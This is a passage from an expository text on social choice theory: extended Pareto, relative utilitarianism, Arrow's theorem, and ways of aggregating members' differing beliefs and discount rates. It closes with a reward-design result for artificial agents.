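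The fourth step of the proof also has a gap. To add an independent utility to a group, this step brings in two people with the same or opposite preferences, but many groups have no such pair. For example, Ann, Ben, Cal and Eve have only three independent utilities between them, and no two of them have the same or opposite preferences. This gap is easier to fill, because the preferences of the pairs determine the group's preference. Börgers and Choo wrote that they did not know whether the theorem and its proof could be repaired.

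### A theorem for preferences that share one ranking

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi repair the result by changing both the axiom and the profiles it covers. They apply extended Pareto to all disjoint coalitions. They also choose two lotteries in advance and allow only preferences that strictly rank the first above the second, so minimal agreement holds in every profile with the same pair. Finally, they require each profile to satisfy richness.

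Under these conditions, with at least four members, a rule satisfies extended Pareto if and only if we can assign a positive weight w(i, Rᵢ) to each member i and each preference Rᵢ that i might have, so that every coalition's common-scale utility is the weighted average of its members' utilities. If Ben's preference changes, only Ben's weight can change. The weights are unique up to a single factor shared by all members and all preferences.

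The proof starts from the single-profile theorem, which gives each member one weight for all coalitions. If Ann and Ben each have the same preferences in two profiles, the pair's preference is the same in both, and so is the ratio of their weights. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi then fix one member with one preference as a reference and compare everyone else with it, much as Dhillon does. As in the single-profile proof, they compare members with identical preferences through a third member. Parts of the proof assume five members, but four are enough if some comparisons go through an extra profile.

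Unlike Dhillon's theorem, this one rules out members who are indifferent between all lotteries and members whose preferences are directly opposed. It therefore covers far fewer profiles. If each member were equally likely to rank the two chosen lotteries either way, independently of the others, only one profile in 16 would qualify for a group of four, and one in 1,024 for a group of ten.

How much this matters depends on the choice. When partners divide a profit, it is safe to assume that each will always prefer getting the whole profit to getting nothing. But everyone must rank the same two lotteries, so the agreed pair might be a large equal share for every partner and no share for any of them. A town deciding whether to build an airport may have no pair of options that every resident is certain to rank the same way. If a member's ranking of the chosen pair reverses, the theorem no longer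 applies, even if the members still agree about some other pair.

### Relative utilitarianism

A group might want a rule that treats everybody alike, so that its preference stays the same when members swap preferences. This requirement is called anonymity. The weight then depends only on the preference, not on who holds it, so w(i, Rᵢ) becomes w(Rᵢ). The group can still be paternalistic, as long as it reduces the weight of everyone with the disfavoured preference.

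Dhillon removes this remaining freedom with a condition called weak independence of irrelevant alternatives. An outcome is redundant if some lottery over the other outcomes is exactly as good for every member. The condition applies to two profiles if each member ranks the lotteries over some set of outcomes the same way in both, and every outcome outside the set is redundant in both. It requires the group to rank the lotteries over that set the same way in both profiles.

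Börgers and Choo use a similar condition, which they call invariance, and show how much it implies. The columns of the table list a series of preferences one member might have over five outcomes.

| Outcome | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
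| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each step changes the member's utility for one outcome, while some other outcome stays at 1 and another at 0. The member's weight depends only on their own preferences, so we can suppose that all the other members are indifferent between these three outcomes. The changing outcome is then redundant before and after the step, because everyone finds it as good as some lottery over the other two. The member's weight relative to the others therefore stays the same. A series of small steps can connect two very different preferences, so every preference has the same weight when its utilities run from 0 to 1.

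The resulting rule is relative utilitarianism, the equally weighted sum of 0-to-1 utilities that Karni and Weymark derived for a single group preference. On the common scale, where the same two lotteries have the values 0 and 1 for everybody, a person's weight is 1 divided by the difference in utility between their best and worst outcomes. If Ben's utilities on this scale run from 0 to 1, his weight is 1. If he comes to value the sea at 4, his weight falls to 1/4. The weights therefore stay fixed when each person's own utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, but can change with preferences on the common scale.

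Dhillon points out that the theorem reaches a full comparison of different people's utilities without assuming any comparison at the start. She attributes this mainly to anonymity, which prevents the group from using different scales for different people.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) apply the rule to a monopolist who can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Production costs nothing. Consumer surplus is what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay. Utilities are scaled so that 0 means no surplus and 1 means the surplus at a price of zero.

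| | Separate prices | Single price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| A student's scaled utility | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| An adult's scaled utility | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The usual measure, total surplus, favours the single price. If there are as many students as adults, relative utilitarianism favours separate prices, because under a single price the students lose a larger share of their possible surplus than the adults gain of theirs. If students make up less than about 29 per cent of the consumers, relative utilitarianism also favours the single price.

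Small changes in preferences can also cause abrupt changes in the group's ranking. In an example by Börgers and Choo, one person values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. Adding the two people's values gives totals of 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. For any ε > 0, the group strictly prefers the middle outcome to any lottery over the other two, but at ε = 0 it is indifferent between all outcomes and lotteries.

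### Relative utilitarianism without coalitions

Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens reached the same rule in 1999 without extended Pareto. According to Börgers and Choo, Dhillon and Mertens used a very weak monotonicity condition and an intricate form of continuity that relative utilitarianism satisfies despite these jumps. Without continuity, their other conditions allow a person's weight to depend on how many others have the same preferences. Extended Pareto rules out this dependence. Dhillon preferred extended Pareto because she saw no clear ethical meaning in continuity.

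Börgers and Choo use a planner's choices for the group to ask how much of one person's gain the planner would give up for another's. Their separability condition requires this rate of exchange to depend only on the two people's preferences. Extended Pareto implies separability, but separability doesn't require coalitions to have preferences. Separability, together with strong Pareto, invariance and a form of anonymity, leads to relative utilitarianism.

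Börgers and Choo assume that each member has a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference, so that the planner's choices reveal every rate. They call this condition "independent prospects", and it is the same as Baucells and Samet's individual prospects. Under this condition, no two members can have the same preferences, and they can't simply swap preferences either. Börgers and Choo therefore define anonymity in terms of members who come arbitrarily close to one another's preferences. Their construction needs more than six times as many outcomes as members, so a committee of ten would need at least 61. It covers profiles arbitrarily close to any profile in which no member is indifferent between all outcomes, but whether a natural set of conditions works for all profiles is an open question.

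### Arrow's theorem and dictators

In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that a group can't combine rankings of three or more options in a way that meets four conditions. Maskin calls these conditions attractive in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. For preferences over lotteries, the conditions are as follows.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every profile of vN-M preferences.
- Pareto: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
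- Non-dictatorship: no member is a dictator.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of lotteries over a set of outcomes depends only on how the members rank those same lotteries.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when everyone has vN-M preferences over lotteries, which reveal more than a simple ranking does. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved a stronger version in 1977, as did Aanund Hylland in 1980. A group that keeps the other three conditions must have a dictator. If it must also satisfy strong Pareto and the vN-M axioms, even a dictatorship is impossible, because the group could not let anyone else break the dictator's ties.

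Rules with positive weights avoid dictatorship by violating independence. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have equal weights, so the group is indifferent between the sea and the mountains. Cal then comes to love a third holiday, the longer trip, and the value of the mountains on Cal's scale falls from 1 to 0.25. Cal still ranks all lotteries over no holiday, the sea and the mountains as before. But the group now values the sea at 1/3 and the mountains at 1/12, so it prefers the sea. This violates independence because Cal's opinion of the longer trip changed how the group ranks the other two holidays.

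The group could restore its indifference by multiplying Cal's weight by 4, but this would reverse another of its preferences. Before the change, the group preferred the sea to a 30 per cent chance of the longer trip, by a total of 1 to 0.9. With Cal's new weight, the totals are 1 for the sea and 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.8 for the chance of the trip. The group now prefers the chance of the trip, although nobody has changed how they rank lotteries over no holiday, the sea and the longer trip. No positive weight for Cal satisfies independence in both comparisons.

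Independence fails even within the restricted domain that Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi emphasise when they explain why their theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility results. All three friends prefer the longer trip to no holiday both before and after Cal's change, so the example stays within that domain.

A dictatorship satisfies independence because, if Ann decides, the group's ranking of any set of lotteries depends only on her ranking of that set. To use a weighted sum, the group must compare the size of Ben's gain with the size of Cal's loss. Their preferences between two holidays don't determine either size, so the group also needs their preferences over other outcomes to set the scale.

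### How much independence should a group want?

Maskin argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a group from considering how strongly people feel. Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with an example by Pearce. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under another. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only the second option would cure. A group that knows only how each child ranks the two options sees four votes against one. If it also knows that each of the four would give up a toy to avoid even a small risk of dying, it can tell that the fifth child has far more at stake.

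Peitler and Schlag also separate two assumptions in Arrow's theorem. The first is that preferences about unavailable outcomes can't affect how the group ranks the available ones. The second, menu independence, is that removing an outcome from the menu can't change how the group ranks the rest. No rule satisfies both assumptions together with anonymity, strong Pareto and the vN-M axioms.

Relaxing either assumption leads to a form of relative utilitarianism. If the group relaxes the first, it scales each person's utilities over all possible outcomes, and if it relaxes the second, it scales them over the current menu. After Cal's change of mind, the group prefers the sea to the mountains under the first method, whether or not the longer trip is available. Under the second, it prefers the sea only when the longer trip is available. Otherwise the group is indifferent, because the mountains are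 then Cal's best option and have a scaled utility of 1.

The relaxed assumptions still apply to outcomes that Peitler and Schlag call comparable. An outcome is comparable if each member finds it as good as some lottery over the other outcomes, but the lottery can differ between members. A redundant outcome requires a single lottery that works for every member, so a condition about comparable outcomes is more demanding than one about redundant outcomes. However, their theorems need no continuity condition and cover every profile, including those with identical or opposite preferences. The theorems assume at least 2n + 4 outcomes for n members, which is 10 for three members and 24 for ten. With fewer than 2n + 1 outcomes, other rules also satisfy their conditions.

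## What if members disagree about probabilities?

The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, but members often have different beliefs about events such as an election or a horse race. If two people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, no preference for the pair satisfies both extended Pareto and expected utility.

### Beliefs as well as utilities

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective expected utility covers choices without known probabilities. The options are acts, each of which gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. Savage showed that if a person's ranking of acts satisfies certain axioms, we can infer from it a utility for each outcome and a single probability for each state. The person values an act at its average utility, weighted by these personal probabilities.

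Suppose a travel company offers Ben and Cal a flexible trip during a ferry strike. They will go to the sea if the strike ends in time and to the mountains if it doesn't. Ben is 90 per cent sure the strike will end in time, and Cal is 90 per cent sure it won't. The alternative is a lottery with a known 70 per cent chance of the longer trip and a 30 per cent chance of no holiday.

| | Ben | Cal | Average of beliefs and utilities |
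|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the strike ends | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the sea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the mountains | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of the flexible trip | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of the lottery | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both prefer the flexible trip because each expects it to lead to their own favourite holiday. If the pair averages their beliefs and utilities, that expectation disappears and together they prefer the lottery.

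Unequal weights don't solve the problem. Let w be the pair's utility for the sea, so that its utility for the mountains is 1 − w, and let q be its probability that the strike ends. The weak part of extended Pareto requires w to be between 0 and 1. Suppose an act gives the longer trip only if the strike ends. Ben and Cal both find this act at least as good as a 10 per cent chance of the longer trip and no better than a 90 per cent chance, so the weak part also requires q to be between 0.1 and 0.9.

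Both are indifferent between the flexible trip and a 90 per cent chance of the longer trip, so the pair must be too:

qw + (1 − q)(1 − w) = 0.9

Neither q nor 1 − q can be more than 0.9, and w and 1 − w add up to 1, so the equation has only two solutions. In one, q is 0.9 and w is 1, which gives the pair Ben's beliefs and utilities. In the other, q is 0.1 and w is 0, which gives the pair Cal's. The weak part therefore allows only a preference with Ben or Cal as dictator. The strict part requires w to be strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes both solutions, so no preference for the pair can satisfy both parts.

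### The impossibility results

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, consider rules that derive the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. If such a rule adopts every belief that all members share and guarantees Pareto optimality, one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

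In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) takes a single profile and requires the members and the group to satisfy Savage's axioms, without assuming that the group handles beliefs and values separately. Weak Pareto conditions then lead to dictatorship, and strong Pareto leaves no solution. These results need technical conditions, which Mongin sets out in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* for a simpler framework that combines acts with lotteries. "Independent" here means that no member's utilities, or no member's beliefs, are a combination of the others'.

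| Members' preferences | Weak Pareto or Pareto weak preference | Strict or strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Independent utilities | The group has one member's beliefs | No rule, unless everyone has the same beliefs |
| Independent beliefs | The group has one member's utilities | No rule, unless all utilities match up to scale and sign |
| Both | The group has one member's beliefs and utilities | No rule |

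Pareto indifference alone also allows the group to reverse one member's utilities.

Harsanyi's theorem still applies at first, so the group's expected utility for acts must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. But this sum usually doesn't correspond to any single set of beliefs and utilities. With equal weights, Ben and Cal contribute the following amounts to the value of an act.

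| | Strike ends | Strike continues |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mountains | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Longer trip | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Judging by the longer trip, the pair gives each state a probability of 0.5. But it then values the sea at 0.9 if the strike ends and 0.1 if it doesn't, while Savage's axioms require a holiday to have the same value in both states.

Dropping that requirement allows everybody to have a positive weight again, because any positively weighted sum of the members' expected utilities is then acceptable. But Mongin rejects this solution because, if utilities can vary freely between states, preferences no longer determine a person's beliefs. A high value for a trip in one state could mean that the person thinks the state likely or enjoys the trip more in it. He also examines an intermediate theory in which utilities can vary but preferences still determine beliefs. The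 impossibility returns in that theory, at least for sets of states in which members' utilities are diverse enough.

Larger groups can sometimes satisfy strong Pareto if their members' beliefs and utilities are not independent. Suppose a sea lover with Cal's beliefs and a mountain lover with Ben's beliefs join Ben and Cal. If all four have equal weight, the average of their expected utilities equals the expected utility calculated from their average beliefs and average utilities. Every member then has a positive weight, and the group's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms.

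This doesn't help with extended Pareto, which also requires a preference for Ben and Cal as a pair. Mongin's two-person result rules out such a preference when two people have different beliefs and their utilities differ by more than scale and sign. One such pair therefore prevents the whole aggregation rule from satisfying extended Pareto, however many other members the group has.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

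One response is to question whether the group should follow Ben and Cal's agreement. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, that a shared preference has no normative force when people hold it for conflicting reasons. He calls this spurious unanimity.

In his example, a poor country with an old way of life is considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to their traditions. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about its effects.

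Mongin argues that whoever decides for the group needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. The reasons have to come from the members' own beliefs and values. When these point in opposite directions, they support neither the shared preference nor its opposite. So Ben and Cal's agreement doesn't settle the matter, but the argument doesn't imply that they should take the lottery.

Such cases are common under Savage's axioms. If two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree for opposite reasons on infinitely many pairs of acts. The impossibility proofs depend on applying the Pareto condition to cases like these.

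A group could respond by respecting agreement only about final outcomes and using its own beliefs for everything else. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse. An outcome that looks final in one description is uncertain in a more detailed one. "A week by the sea", for instance, could be sunny or wet. As the descriptions become more detailed, the group's preference between two options can keep reversing.

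### Respecting agreement when beliefs agree

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) keeps the Pareto condition but applies it to fewer choices. In its example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85 per cent sure of winning, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 for each, so both prefer to fight. But their average utility is −2 whoever wins, so a group that weights them equally would prefer no duel, whatever its beliefs.

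The restricted condition covers only acts for which all members agree on each outcome's probability. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be too. The condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs, with the belief weights adding up to 1.

A condition about shared beliefs also determines how to combine different ones. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. All members are indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting it if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of 50 per cent. Savage's axioms let us divide events as finely as we like, so if the group's belief weren't a weighted sum of the members' beliefs, we could construct an event that every member considers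 50 per cent likely and the group doesn't.

The theorem doesn't guarantee positive weights, because weights can be negative and a dictatorship satisfies the condition. Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions can make both sets of weights positive, but utilities and beliefs need separate conditions. For utilities, replacing indifference with strong Pareto is enough. Applying extended Pareto to these acts would restore the original theorem for utilities, with each member keeping the same positive weight in every coalition.

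That doesn't protect anyone's beliefs. A group that copied Ann's beliefs would still agree with everyone about the acts the condition covers, because everyone agrees with Ann about those acts. Mongin and Pivato state the result with positive weights on both utilities and beliefs, but the positive weights on beliefs require a further condition. One such condition is that if every member considers one event at least as likely as another, and someone considers it strictly more likely, then the group must also consider it strictly more likely.

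Mongin and Pivato also show that agreement in beliefs can be misleading. In their example, two people start with the same beliefs about three states. The first then learns that the third state is false, and the second learns that the first state is false.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| First person, after learning | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
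| Second person, after learning | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Both now think that a bet that pays in states 1 and 3 has a 96 per cent chance of paying, and they prefer it to one that pays only in state 2. They agree on the probabilities and on the value of the prize, so the restricted condition would have the group choose the first bet. But their combined information shows that state 2 is certain, so the first bet is sure to lose. Mongin uses a similar example with balls drawn from an urn, and points out that the example depends on people not hearing each other's opinions. Once they do, they can work out what the others have seen and correct their own beliefs.

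### Ruling out bets

Agreement can be worth respecting even when beliefs differ. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the example of a computer scientist with an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the initial $1 million. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but can't bear the risk. An investor who doesn't mind risk offers the $1 million for half the profit. The investor puts the chance of success at only 30 per cent, but the deal is still worth 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on average. Each would still want the deal using the other's estimate.

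Two people might each bet a dollar on the price of oil because one thinks the probability of a high price is 2/3 and the other thinks it is 1/3. One person's gain is the other's loss, so they could not both expect to profit if they agreed on the probability.

The no-betting condition separates these cases. A change passes only if everyone it affects strictly prefers it and some single belief would make them all prefer it if they all held it. Nobody in the group needs to actually hold that belief. Ben and Cal's preference for the flexible trip over a 70 per cent chance of the longer trip fails, because Ben would need a probability above 0.7 that the strike ends and Cal would need one below 0.3. Their preference for the flexible trip over a 40 per cent chance of the longer one passes, because any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 would do. The duel fails because each gentleman would need his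 own chance of winning to be above 5/6.

This approach uses weighted sums only to test whether a suitable shared belief exists. One exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected members' utilities, the weighted sum rises in at least one state. With equal weights, the flexible trip is worth 0.5 in both states, less than the 0.7 from the 70 per cent chance, so it fails the test.

The condition therefore gives members no fixed weights in utilities or in beliefs. Anyone affected by a change can block its endorsement by not preferring it, but the group has no ranking when members disagree. This suits a regulator deciding which financial trades to welcome better than a committee that has to choose. The condition also doesn't solve the problem of private information. In the three-state example, both people prefer the losing bet, and there is a single belief under which both would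 prefer it, so the condition endorses their mistake.

### Combining beliefs by multiplication

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks that the group also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as a rational person would, when everybody learns that an event has occurred. Averaging beliefs doesn't allow this, as another version of the duel shows. The second gentleman might have a superior weapon. If he does, he wins, and otherwise the stronger man wins.

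| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose both gentlemen learn that there is no superior weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group's probability that the first man is stronger should rise to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. But the gentlemen's own probabilities are now 0.94 and 0.50, which average only 0.72. In this version, the group values a win for the first man at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2, so the duel is worth about 0.08 at a probability of 0.83 and −0.19 at 0.72. A group that planned to allow the duel if there was no superior weapon would therefore abandon that plan after learning that there was none.

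Dietrich solves this by averaging utilities as before but combining beliefs geometrically. For each state, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's belief weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all states. The ratio between two states' probabilities then depends only on the members' ratios for those two states. Ruling out a third state doesn't change these ratios, so the group gets the same answer, about 0.80 in the example, whether it combines beliefs before or after learning.

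He proves that, when the members' utilities are fixed and there are at least three states, these are the only rules that satisfy three conditions. The group must update by Bayes' rule, its preferences must change continuously with the members' preferences, and it must satisfy Pareto indifference whenever all members have the same beliefs about everything.

The basic theorem allows belief weights of zero and utility weights of any sign. Two stronger conditions make both weights positive for every member. For utilities, the group must satisfy strong Pareto whenever all members have the same beliefs. For beliefs, the group must update even when only one member learns something, which it couldn't do if that member's belief weight were zero. If utilities can change too, the weights may depend on utilities but not on beliefs.

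Geometric combination also gives the right answer in the three-state example. The first person gives state 3 a probability of zero and the second gives state 1 a probability of zero, so the products for both states are zero and the group is certain of state 2. A drawback is that if someone rules out a state by mistake, the others can't outweigh the zero.

A drawback of these rules is that the group can go against a unanimous preference whenever its members' beliefs differ at all, even if they agree about every probability that matters to the choice. Dietrich conjectures that, to also satisfy the restricted condition for acts with agreed probabilities, a rule would have to put all the belief weight on one member.

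### Different discount rates

A similar problem arises when members discount the future at different rates, as Pitis (2023) shows in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, a paper on reward design for artificial agents. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. In his example, an agent adds up two objectives. Play gives 0.5 per period and keeps half its value with each period of delay, while work gives 0.3 and keeps 90 per cent. Working forever is worth 3, but playing once and then working forever is worth 3.2, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1. Pitis proves that no Markovian reward can combine objectives with arbitrary discount rates if the combined preferences must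 satisfy the vN-M axioms, Pareto indifference and consistency over time, and every objective must count. To keep to its plan, the agent would have to multiply the weight of play relative to work by 0.5/0.9 each period, though both weights could stay positive.
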